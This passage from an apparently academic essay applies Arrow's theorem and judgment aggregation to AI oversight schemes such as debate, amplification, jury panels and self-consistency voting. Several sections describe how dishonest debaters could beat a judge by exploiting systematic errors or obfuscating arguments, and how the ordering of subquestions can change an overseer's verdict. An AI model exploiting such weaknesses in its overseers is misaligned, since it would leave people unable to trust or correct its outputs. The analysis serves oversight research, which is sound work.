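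Stegenga also observes that philosophers have no agreed list of criteria, so it is unclear which criteria count as the voters. The choice of list can change the result. If the judge splits accuracy into accuracy of facts and accuracy of reasoning, and both rank the answers ABC, then A still beats B but now ties with C, two criteria to two. No answer beats A any more, although the answers are unchanged. If the judge adds scores instead, and each part gets the old accuracy score, the split has the same effect as doubling the weight of accuracy.

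There has been a similar dispute in engineering design, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the fields that have used Arrow's framework. A designer working alone may have to weigh the cost, weight and strength of a part. Around 2000, Scott and Antonsson argued that Arrow's theorem is not an obstacle to such decisions. Franssen argued in 2005 that it is. The examples above suggest that the answer depends on the task. If a client will pay a known price for each kilogram saved, the designer can convert weight into money and add it to the cost. If the part must also look elegant, there may be no such price, and the designer may only be able to rank the options by elegance.

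### Grading on a common scale

Gaertner and Wüthrich propose a way to get comparable scores even when each criterion supplies only a ranking. A scientist gives every theory one of five verdicts on each criterion, from "insufficient" to "very high", and adds up the corresponding points. The standard for a verdict may differ between criteria. High accuracy could mean agreement with the data to a certain number of decimal places, while high simplicity could mean that the main equation has an exact solution. But the same verdict counts equally on every criterion, which they express as "sufficient means sufficient". This rule meets Arrow's conditions, restated for scores.

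They argue that a research project provides the standards. For example, someone trying to build a more efficient engine has some idea of how accurate a theory must be to help. They present this as a rational reconstruction of how scientists could choose and do not claim that scientists actually work this way.

The result can depend on how many verdicts the judge can choose from. Suppose the judge in the example uses only three: "high" for scores of 8 or more, "sufficient" for 5 to 7 and "insufficient" for anything lower, worth 3, 2 and 1 points. Each answer gets one of each verdict, so the three answers tie at 6 points, although B won on the ten-point scale. Gaertner and Wüthrich describe a similar case in which two scientists agree on how two theories rank on every criterion. One scientist uses three verdicts and is indifferent between the theories, while the other uses two and prefers one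 theory.

Boyer-Kassem also uses common grades but does not add them, because the numbers attached to grades such as "good" and "fair" are arbitrary. He recommends Majority Judgment, a voting method developed by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki. It gives each theory its median grade and breaks ties using the grades around the median. If the scores in the table are grades on a common scale, the medians are 5 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so C wins.

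The median also limits the effect of errors. If A's accuracy grade were corrected from 9 to 5, its total would fall from 17 to 13, but its median would still be 5. Boyer-Kassem adapts a theorem by Balinski and Laraki to show that infinitely many rules for combining grades meet his versions of Arrow's conditions. Majority Judgment is the only one of these rules that also resists a certain kind of error when two theories are polarised, meaning that the higher one theory's grade on a criterion, the lower the other's.

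The result still depends on how the criteria are weighted. In Boyer-Kassem's example, an astronomer around 1600 grades two theories on accuracy, consistency and simplicity. Ptolemy's theory gets "good", "good" and "fair", and Copernicus's gets "good", "bad" and "very good". Both have a median of "good", and Ptolemy's wins the tie-break because its grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's theory wins.

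Both proposals depend on the grades meaning the same thing for every criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when voters may have very different thresholds for awarding grades, the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies again. A single judge has an advantage over a group because one person sets all the thresholds. But to set common grades, the judge still has to weigh the criteria against each other, for example by deciding that "good" accuracy is worth as much as "good" harmlessness.

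### Whether the brain supplies a common unit

In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2011), discussed a proposal to give an AI system the goals that humanity would converge on after ideal reflection. Arrow's theorem seemed to be an obstacle because people's preferences might not converge completely. Muehlhauser suggested that the brain encodes preferences cardinally, in nerve impulses per second, and that this makes it possible to meet Arrow's conditions. If brains did measure everything in this one unit, a judge would not have to invent a way to weigh different considerations against each other.

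Wei Dai objected in a comment on the post that few people see ordinal preferences as the main obstacle. Economists already tend to represent a person's preferences with cardinal utilities, but changing the zero point or unit of the scale leaves those preferences the same, so there is no obvious natural way to combine two people's utilities. A brain might use one particular scale internally, but Dai thought it morally indefensible to let that scale decide how much each person counts. Another commenter pointed out that someone who could multiply their own utilities by 100 would make the same choices but have far more influence on the group. Kaj Sotala doubted the neuroscience, saying it might dangerously oversimplify a complex system.

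The post and Dai's reply are about combining different people's preferences. Dai's moral objection is much weaker when the idea is applied to a single judge, because nobody loses influence when the judge's brain responds more strongly to accuracy than to harmlessness. Scott Alexander's worry in the comments, that the signals may measure something closer to wanting than to approving, still applies. A judge can feel drawn to a vivid answer and still think, on reflection, that a duller one is better. A common unit in the brain could explain how the judge makes choices even if those choices don't reflect the judge's considered values.

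### Which judges face the problem

Whether a judge ranks answers consistently depends more on how they combine their criteria than on how many they have. A judge with ten criteria who gives each answer a total score, using the same scales and weights every time, will always have a consistent ranking. But if a judge with three criteria compares answers two at a time and picks the one that wins on more criteria, they may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

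The weights have to stay the same from one comparison to the next. Suppose the judge in the example adds scores but sometimes gives double weight to whichever criterion seems most important at the moment. If accuracy counts double when A is compared with B, A wins 26 to 24. With equal weights, B beats C 18 to 17. If usefulness counts double when C is compared with A, C wins 25 to 22. The cycle returns even though the judge uses cardinal scores in every comparison.

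A judge with no stable exchange rate between criteria could decline to rank some answers. The essay *why subagents* describes a single agent as a committee that approves a change only if no member is worse off. Such an agent avoids cycles, but it keeps whatever it already has when its members disagree. In the example, no answer is at least as good as another on every criterion, so the judge would stay with whichever came first. Boyer-Kassem allows something similar when a university decides which theories to teach, since it can teach both, but a debate judge has to name a winner.

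Consistency does not determine which ranking the judge should have. Putting accuracy first selects A, adding the ten-point scores selects B, and comparing medians selects C. Okasha similarly concludes that in science, richer information avoids Arrow's problem but leads back to Kuhn's, where many rules are acceptable and nothing determines which one to use. Two consistent overseers who give identical scores could therefore train a model towards different answers by using different rules.

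## Formal analysis of debate: what happens when the judge's preferences form a cycle

A judge whose preferences form a cycle can still name a winner in every debate, so training goes ahead and the debaters adapt to the verdicts. A small game, reconstructed based on the 2018 protocol, shows what they learn. It represents the arguments only by how often each answer wins.

Two debaters each pick an answer without seeing the other's choice and argue for it, and the judge then picks a winner. The winner scores 1 and the loser −1. If the verdict is uncertain, a debater's expected score is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, so a 90% chance of winning gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Debaters who pick the same answer each win half the time, so their expected score is 0. The game is zero-sum because the two debaters' scores always add up to 0. It is in equilibrium when neither debater could raise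 its expected score by changing only its own strategy.

### A judge with a favourite answer

Suppose the judge ranks answer A above B and B above C, and always follows that ranking. If both debaters pick A, each earns 0, and a debater who switches to B or C loses, so both picking A is an equilibrium. It is the only one, because a debater who sometimes picks B or C loses on those occasions to an opponent who always picks A, but could guarantee 0 by always picking A. The trained system therefore answers A.

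The judge does not need a full ranking for this. A only has to beat each rival more than half the time, so a cycle among worse answers doesn't matter. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design's quality by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, which here is A. When the judge's preferences form a cycle through all the answers, no single answer is the most persuasive.

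### A judge with a cycle

Now suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.6 and C to A with probability 0.7. The table gives the payoff to a debater who picks the answer on the left.

| | Opponent picks A | Opponent picks B | Opponent picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

No single answer is safe. A debater who always picks C loses on average to one who picks B, and so on round the cycle. The equilibrium is a random mixture, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to the payoff at stake between the other two. The proportions for A, B and C are 0.2 : 0.4 : 0.8, which gives probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Against an opponent who plays this mixture, each answer earns zero:

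- A earns 0.8 × 2/7 − 0.4 × 4/7 = 0.
- B earns −0.8 × 1/7 + 0.2 × 4/7 = 0.
- C earns 0.4 × 1/7 − 0.2 × 2/7 = 0.

B suffers the heaviest defeat but appears twice as often as A, because only B beats C. A system that learned this mixture would answer the same question differently on different occasions. Whichever answer it gave, the judge would prefer one of the others more than half the time.

A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison from the same judge would rank A first, whereas debate would favour C. The reward model's ranking follows from a result on Borda scores that Halpern and colleagues present, because A wins 60% of the time averaged over its two rivals, while C wins 55% and B 35%. The reward predictor that Irving and colleagues proposed for debate need not cause this difference, because it predicts the verdict on a whole exchange and can reproduce a cycle.

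Training may not settle on the mixture. If one debater leans towards A, the other gains by moving to C. The first then gains by moving to B, and the other by moving to A. Irving and colleagues know of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play. They describe a different loop, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, so one can start lying again and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such loops, but they say it is not guaranteed to.

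### Choosing in turn

In the vacation example, Alice names her destination before Bob names his. With a cyclic judge, this order gives Bob an advantage, because he can always pick an answer that the judge prefers to hers:

| First answer | Best reply | Chance that the second debater wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 70% |
| B | A | 90% |
| C | B | 60% |

If the judge always followed these preferences, the second debater would win whatever the first one said, so the verdicts would give the first no reason to choose one answer over another. With the probabilities in the table, however, the first debater's least bad choice is C.

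Irving and colleagues discuss such advantages without mentioning cycles, and suggest three remedies. The debaters can move simultaneously, which leads back to the mixture. They can hold two debates with the roles reversed, which is fair to both, but in each debate the first debater still names C and the second names B. Or the first debater can receive a head start, like the extra points in Go that offset the advantage of moving first. A head start worth 0.2 would make this game even, but it would not show which answer is best.

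### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Social choice theorists call the equilibrium mixture a maximal lottery, which is a lottery over the options that no option beats on average. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn analysed such lotteries in 1984 as a way for voters to choose when majority preferences may form a cycle. In an election, 0.9 would be the share of voters who prefer A to B.

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023, which trains language models towards the same kind of equilibrium. It uses a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer, and searches for a way of responding that no alternative beats on average. According to Halpern and colleagues, this avoids compressing pairwise preferences into a single score. In 2025, Maura-Rivero and colleagues explicitly linked the method to maximal lotteries, though the match is only approximate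 when training also penalises departures from the initial language model. Debate resembles Nash learning with an exchange of arguments before each verdict, although this comparison is again a reconstruction.

One advantage of a maximal lottery is that it handles near-copies of an answer better than Borda scores do. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many versions of the same answer, and that Borda scores are sensitive to this. Suppose someone adds a reworded copy of A that ties with A and does equally well against B and C. A's average win rate falls from 60% to about 57%, while C's rises from 55% to 60%, so C now has the highest Borda score. In the debate game, A and its copy split A's original probability of 1/7, and the probabilities of B and C don't change.

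A maximal lottery gives up Arrow's social ordering condition. It accepts any set of pairwise preferences but outputs probabilities instead of a ranking. Ranking the options by those probabilities would again violate independence. C would come first, B second and A last, although the judge prefers A to B nine times out of ten. Without C, both debaters would always pick A, so A would rank above B.

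If every voter has a consistent ranking, the lottery respects unanimity, meaning it gives no probability to an answer that everyone ranks below some other answer. This guarantee doesn't hold for a single judge with cyclic preferences. If the judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the lottery gives each answer a probability of 1/3, including B, even though the only voter prefers A to B.

The game depends only on the probabilities, not on how many people produce them, so an inconsistent judge is equivalent to a group for this purpose. In Condorcet's example, every majority is two to one. A single judge who wavers equally between the three voters' rankings would produce the same probabilities, and the debaters would learn the same mixture.

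The judge in the example above is even less consistent. Any ranking of three answers agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so if a judge only wavered between rankings, the probabilities of those preferences would add up to at most 2. This judge's probabilities add up to 2.2, so the judge must hold all three preferences at once at least a fifth of the time.

### How far argument can remove a cycle

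A debate judge hears arguments before choosing, so a cycle in the judge's preferences matters only if it remains after the arguments. Some cycles come from missing facts. Suppose C is the correct answer, and the judge prefers B only because of a misconception that C's defender can clear up. If this cuts B's chance against C from 60% to 40%, C beats both rivals and both debaters always pick it. The argument needs to reverse only this one preference, but weakening it is not enough. If B's chance falls only to 51%, the debaters in equilibrium still pick B about 33% of the time and A about 2%.

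Argument may do less to resolve a cycle that comes from conflicting criteria. The debater defending A can urge the judge to put accuracy first, while C's defender argues for usefulness. If each succeeds against a different opponent, their arguments maintain the cycle. A judge who gave each criterion a fixed weight would avoid this, but a debate follows only one line of argument, so the weights may never be examined. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the considerations and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may fail on hard-to-supervise tasks because it has no good solution for combining correlated evidence.

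A debater could also point out the cycle to support a fourth answer, that none of the other three is best, though the cycle does not show which of the three preferences the judge should drop. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully justifies it, for example by arguing that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, but they caution that debate would be useless if such admissions always won. If the fourth answer beats each of the others more than half the time, it becomes the equilibrium choice, and the system reports the cycle instead of answering at random.

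One proposed check for whether a debate has converged is to ask for the judge's opinion after different statements. If the opinion still swings with every statement at the end, the method is not working. This check applies to one debate at a time, so it can miss a cycle. A judge can settle firmly in each of the three debates and still have cyclic preferences, which only show up when someone compares the verdicts. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens with real judges.

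### What the debate theorems assume about the judge

The 2018 complexity result avoids cycles because it covers only yes-or-no questions, which a fixed function H decides. The theorist also chooses H to suit each problem, so the result does not establish that any particular person's judgments would match H's outputs.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting the primes up to a very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false, so Bob can point to a false one. They keep halving the range until a single number remains, and H checks whether it is prime.

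Suppose the judge H answers yes to "Is A better than B?", "Is B better than C?" and "Is C better than A?". Each answer is correct by H's standard, so Bob has no false part to point to, even though no single ranking is consistent with all three. The theorem does not require answers to different questions to be consistent with each other, so optimal play would reproduce the cycle.

Later theory mostly keeps a fixed judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that gives one yes-or-no answer to each question. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. On that view, the judge cannot be mistaken, so a cycle in the judge's preferences becomes part of the standard of correctness.

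Other theorems reduce the judge's work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of s elementary steps, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, so 23 bits are enough for about a million steps. Most of those bits identify the step to check. This saves human time, but one mistaken check can decide the debate. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the judge makes no errors.

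*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) allows for more uncertainty and addresses a problem with earlier protocols, in which a dishonest debater could split an easy question into parts so hard that neither side could find the flaw. In the new protocol, Alice splits the question and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part until they reach one that a human judges directly.

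An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts cannot greatly change the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Removing that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so if each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority finding has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. A revised definition of stability corrected an error in the original theorem. If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects even a correct claim, but an honest Bob can still beat false claims on average.

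Stability protects against imprecise parts, but each question put to the human still has one fixed answer. Whether Alice's answer is correct therefore depends on the human oracle and not on what Bob proposes, so moving first does not hurt her here, although it hurts the first debater in the cyclic game. With a cyclic oracle, the correct answer to "Is A the best of the three?" is no, and the same holds for B and C.

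### Judges who make mistakes

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* replaces the fixed answer with a probability distribution, so a person may answer the same question differently at different times. It separates random errors, which repeating the question can average out, from systematic errors, which the protocol can avoid only by using different questions.

Repeating the judgment makes the verdicts more predictable but does not remove the cycle. Suppose the judge in the example decides each pair by the majority of nine independent verdicts. A's chance against B rises from 90% to 99.9%, B's chance against C from 60% to 73%, and C's chance against A from 70% to 90%. The equilibrium probabilities become about 21% for A, 35% for B and 44% for C. With more repetitions, they approach one third each.

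To deal with systematic errors, the post assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob may overrule the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors. This rule guards against false claims, but it can also defeat true ones that rest on a few crucial judgments.

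The fraction also depends on which questions count. A judge may be reliable on questions people normally meet but unreliable on the unusual ones that trained debaters reach. A commenter on the post asks how anyone could measure ε when the correct answers are unknown. One reply suggests checking answers against those of larger expert teams with more time. Another suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly.

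In Zhang and colleagues' model, the human instead questions a single AI system and accepts its claim only after a series of checks, some of which the human may carry out wrongly. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass but give a true claim more chances to fail. If the system always answers adequately and the human carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes five checks is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The model covers only statements that are definitely true or false, so it leaves out preferences between answers when only the judge's values settle the matter.

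### The theoretical case for a jury

In 2026, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued that several different judges may be safer than one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris and colleagues showed how systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and proposed diverse juries as a possible remedy. They also stressed a jury's performance on the worst claims that debaters could reach, because a good average may hide a weakness that debaters find during training.

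Diversity matters because judges who err on different claims can outvote each other's mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is always wrong about one third of the possible claims and right about the rest. A dishonest debater can beat any one of them by arguing only about claims that judge gets wrong. The majority is always right if no two judges are wrong about the same claim, but if all three are wrong about the same third, the majority is wrong about it too.

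Errors usually overlap in part. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much a larger panel helps. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

With ε = 0.3, this expression is 0.21 for one judge and 0.023 for nine judges with independent errors. With r = 0.5, it is 0.117 for nine judges and never falls below 0.105, no matter how many judges are added.

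A larger panel can even make verdicts less accurate. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right about a claim, a majority of three independent judges is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%. Debaters who look for claims that judges usually get wrong would therefore gain from facing a larger panel. Experiments are needed to show how real panels perform.

A jury also brings back the aggregation problem that a single judge seemed to avoid. Majority voting can remove one judge's cycle, since two judges who rank the answers A, B, C will outvote a third whose preferences are cyclic, but it can also create a cycle that no individual judge has. If a question has a correct answer and a majority recognises it in every pairing, that answer wins even if the others form a cycle, but questions of value lack this safeguard.

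Giving some judges more influence changes the problem but doesn't remove it. The UK's AI Security Institute asks whether weighting raters' judgments by their stated confidence would improve training. This adds cardinal information, but it works as intended only if different people mean much the same thing by 80% confidence. Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people who judge better. But if three judges have weights of 3, 1 and 1, the first always outvotes the other two and is therefore a dictator in Arrow's sense.

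## Formal analysis of amplification: when copies of one model act as voters

A jury adds judges to debate, but amplification already relies on many runs of a model, even with a single human overseer. Whether those runs act as separate voters depends on how the overseer uses them.

| Use of copies | Example | What combines conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy answers a different part of a question | One copy estimates a transit design's cost and another its usefulness | The human, if the answers contradict each other or favour different designs |
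| Several copies answer the same question | Three copies say whether the city can afford the design | A vote, if the copies disagree |
| Many sampled answers become training data | A successor learns from thousands of recorded answers | The training loss, if answers to the same question differ |

Christiano and colleagues' protocol relies on the first and third uses, but their experiments also contain a small case of the second. To find the first step on the shortest path from x to y, the program standing in for the human asks a copy for a candidate. It then gets a second candidate by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are directly linked to x, it asks for their distances to y and returns the one closer to y. This settles the conflict because distances are numbers on a common scale, which competing views of a transit design may not be.

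Voting more often can improve reliability. If an answer depends on ten subanswers, each independently right 99% of the time, all ten are right only about 90% of the time. Taking the majority answer of three copies for each subanswer raises the chance that all ten are right to 99.7%.

### When copies agree

If several copies have the same weights, question and context, and each always chooses the most probable next word, they all give the same answer. Any voting rule that respects unanimity then returns that answer, so a thousand copies have the same effect as one voter. Each copy is also a dictator in Arrow's sense, but only because the set-up rules out every profile in which copies differ.

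Agreement does not make the answer right, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out.

Three things can break the agreement:

- **Context.** In amplification, the human can split a long document so that each copy needs only part of it. Copies that read different parts may reach different conclusions.
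- **Random sampling.** Most systems choose words partly at random. This lets a model try different lines of reasoning but, as *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) notes, makes its final answers less consistent.
- **Wording.** One copy may have to say whether a design is affordable, and another whether the city can pay for it without raising fares. The human may treat the two answers as settling the same point.

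Impossibility theorems apply to conflicting inputs whatever their cause, so they can apply to copies of one model even if Christiano and colleagues are right that the copies have no conflicting preferences.

### Votes on a single question

Sampling a model several times and returning the commonest answer is a widely used technique called self-consistency. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats the vote as an estimate of the probabilities the model gives to different answers. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves how quickly the estimate improves. If the most probable answer has probability a₁ and the others have probabilities a₂, a₃ and so on, then N samples pick the most probable answer with a probability of at least

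1 − Σₖ e^(−N(√a₁ − √aₖ)²), where k runs over the other answers.

If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a vote picks the most likely answer at least 92% of the time with 100 samples and at least 99% of the time with 200. If the correct answer is the one with a 30% probability, a vote of 100 samples picks it at most 8% of the time.

On a single question, then, a large vote mainly shows which answer the model was already most likely to give. This supports the view that the copies amount to one mind. But the vote still violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose 40% of copies choose A, 35% choose B and 25% choose C, so A wins. If the human rules out C and the copies that chose it switch to B, then B wins by 60% to 40%.

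Copies can also rank the answers instead of naming one. Arrow's theorem then applies directly, with each copy as a voter, if the voting rule must handle every combination of rankings. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) reports that researchers have applied the Borda count and instant-runoff voting to repeated samples, with modest gains over choosing the most common answer.

Copies of one model should provide comparable cardinal information, because 80% confidence should mean the same thing from each copy. Comparable confidence scores may make a voting rule coherent without making its answers more accurate. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations improved on a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

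### Three statements that do not fit together

A different problem arises when copies vote on several connected statements. Suppose a city should build a transit line only if it can afford the line (p) and enough people will use it (q). Three copies read different documents and give these judgments:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 3 | No | Yes | No |
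| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each copy is consistent, but the majority accepts p and q separately while rejecting "p and q". Legal scholars had noticed the same pattern in courts, where it is known as the doctrinal paradox or discursive dilemma. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid and two may find that the defendant broke it, while only one finds both and so holds the defendant liable.

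*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether the paradox matters in practice. For sampled copies, the paradox can become more likely as more copies vote. Suppose each copy accepts p and q independently, each with probability 0.6, and accepts "p and q" only if it accepts both, which happens with probability 0.36. Three copies produce the paradox about 12% of the time, but 101 copies produce it about 96% of the time, because a large vote almost always matches the model's most probable answer to each question. If the probabilities for p and q are both 0.8, a copy accepts the conjunction with probability 0.64. The paradox then occurs about 10% of the time with three copies and 15% with seven, but well under 1% with 101.

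### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, ask whether any other rule could avoid the problem. They consider at least two voters and a list of statements that includes p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". Each voter's judgments must be complete (accepting every statement or its negation), consistent (never accepting both a statement and its negation) and deductively closed (accepting whatever follows from the accepted statements). The group's judgments must meet the same standards, and the rule must satisfy universal domain, anonymity and systematicity. The first two are the same as in May's theorem, but apply to sets of judgments instead of single votes. Systematicity requires the group's judgment on a statement to depend only on which voters accept it, in the same way for every statement.

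They proved that no rule can do all this. The example contains the main step of the proof. Two of the three copies accept p, two accept q and two accept "not both p and q". By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, its judgments are inconsistent. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which implies p, a statement it has not accepted.

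Anonymity suits copies even better than people, since there is usually no reason to give one copy's judgment more weight than another's. It is less suitable when only one copy has read the budget. Systematicity is also questionable, because the human may want different standards of evidence for cost and for passenger numbers.

Universal domain is unnecessary if the copies differ in only one respect. Suppose a lenient copy accepts p and q, a stricter one accepts only p, and the strictest accepts neither. The majority then accepts p and rejects both q and "p and q", as the middle copy does. In List and Pettit's general version of this condition, the voters can be lined up so that, for any given statement, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. If the number of voters is odd, the majority then always agrees with the median voter. The three copies in the transit example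 cannot be ordered this way.

### How the theorem relates to Arrow's

In a later paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare their theorem with Arrow's and find that neither is a simple consequence of the other. Their theorem assumes anonymity, which is stronger than Arrow's non-dictatorship because it rules out any unequal treatment of voters. It also assumes systematicity, which is stronger than Arrow's independence because it also requires the rule to treat all statements alike. But their theorem does not need Arrow's Pareto condition.

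The two problems share a structure, because a preference for A over B can be rewritten as accepting the statement "A is better than B". In Condorcet's example, majorities accept "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" but reject "A is better than C", which violates transitivity.

*Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) uses this translation to derive Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties. It proves that if the statements are connected closely enough, the only rules that satisfy universal domain, independence and unanimity and always yield complete and consistent judgments are dictatorships. Statements that rank three or more options are connected closely enough, but the statements p, q and "p and q" are not.

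For those three statements, one option is for the group to accept a statement if every copy accepts it and to accept its negation otherwise. All copies accept "p and q" exactly when all accept p and all accept q, so the group's judgments are consistent, and no copy is a dictator. The rule violates systematicity because accepting p requires every copy's support, while accepting "not p" requires only one copy's. In the transit example, the rule rejects both p and q even though two of the three copies accept each. This caution may suit a question about whether an action is safe, but with many copies the rule can often reject true statements. If each of 20 copies independently accepts a true statement 95% of the time, all 20 accept it only 36% of the time.

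Giving some copies more weight while keeping systematicity does not avoid the impossibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pauly and van Hees proved in 2006 that the impossibility remains when non-dictatorship replaces anonymity. Hedged answers can also lead to dictatorship. Nagai and Ono (2026) prove this in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* for certain sets of statements only about what must or may be true.

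### What the human at the top can see

The main defense of a single overseer is that the human makes the final decision and so settles every conflict. List and Pettit include this among the ways around their theorem. A group can adopt one person's judgments outright, or let that person decide only when the votes are inconsistent. Both options give up anonymity, which matters little when the other voters are copies of a model with no claim to an equal say.

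However, the person in authority in List and Pettit's account already has a complete and consistent set of judgments. In amplification, the human asks copies about p and q because the whole question is too hard for the human to judge alone. The human's answer therefore depends on the copies' answers, which can be inconsistent even if the human's own judgments are consistent.

The human also sees very little of the process. If every question splits into five at each of four levels, there are 780 subanswers below the original question, and the human at the top sees only five of them directly. The human predictor in the 2018 implementation never sees the whole context either.

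BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, illustrates this kind of decomposition with the task of summarising a book. Copies summarise each page, then each chapter from the page summaries, then the book from the chapter summaries. A person checking only the last step could miss a contradiction between two pages if the chapter summaries leave out the relevant details.

In the transit example, what the human can notice depends on which answers arrive:

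| The human sees | What the human can tell |
|---|---|
| Every copy's judgment on every statement | The majority is inconsistent, and which copies disagree |
| The majority's verdict on all three statements | The majority is inconsistent, but not how the copies divided |
| The majority's verdicts on p and q only | Nothing seems wrong, and the city should build |
| The majority's verdict on "p and q" only | Nothing seems wrong, and the city should not build |

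The process can include some checks. In the shortest-path task, the program tests whether the point a copy names as the first step is linked to the starting point, and returns a question mark instead of a distance if it is not. The test works because questions about individual links always receive the correct answer. The human has no comparable test for whether a city can afford a tunnel.

Returning a question mark gives up completeness, an option List and Pettit also consider. With three statements, a group stays consistent if it accepts a statement or its negation only when more than two thirds of the voters do. In the transit example, every majority is exactly two thirds, so the group accepts nothing. List and Pettit warn that a group would be unable to act if it often failed to reach a judgment.

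### Deciding by premises or by conclusion

A human who notices the inconsistency still has to resolve it. They can accept the majority's judgments on the premises, p and q, and conclude that the city should build, or follow the majority on the conclusion itself and conclude that it should not. Both options violate systematicity by giving some statements priority over others.

Deciding by premises can produce a conclusion that every copy rejects. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker accepts a different pair of these premises, so each premise has a majority, but nobody supports the sacrifice. In amplification, copies that each judge only one premise would never reveal that they all reject the conclusion.

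Deciding by conclusion respects the copies' overall judgments but leaves the premises undecided, as List explains in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*. The human would know that the copies oppose the line, but not whether the problem is cost or passenger numbers. Deciding this way also defeats much of the purpose of amplification, which splits up questions because a single copy cannot reliably answer them whole.

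A third possibility is to settle the statements in order and make each new judgment fit the earlier ones. In the transit example, the order determines the result:

| Order | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, then q, then "p and q" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "p and q", then p, then q | Yes | No | No |
| "p and q", then q, then p | No | Yes | No |

Whoever chooses the order of the subquestions can therefore change the answer without changing any copy's judgments.

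If the question has a correct answer, accuracy is one basis for choosing a method. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compare the two main methods using Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each premise is true half the time, and each copy judges each premise correctly 60% of the time, with all these events independent. Their formulas give the following results:

| | 3 copies | 101 copies |
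|---|---|---|
| Deciding by premises: correct conclusion | 71% | 98% |
| Deciding by conclusion: correct conclusion | 73% | 75% |
| Deciding by premises: correct for the right reasons | 42% | 96% |
| Deciding by conclusion: correct for the right reasons | 30% | Under 1% |

With only three copies, deciding by conclusion is slightly more accurate than deciding by premises, because mistakes about the premises can still lead to the right conclusion. With 101 copies, deciding by conclusion almost always rejects the conjunction, which is correct in the three quarters of cases where at least one premise is false. Deciding by premises is always more likely to reach the right conclusion for the right reasons.

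These figures support deciding by premises in large groups, but only if the voters' errors are independent. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that correlated errors undermine even panels of language models. If most copies misjudge the cost for the same reason, adding more copies will mostly add votes for the false premise.

### Training a successor on conflicting answers

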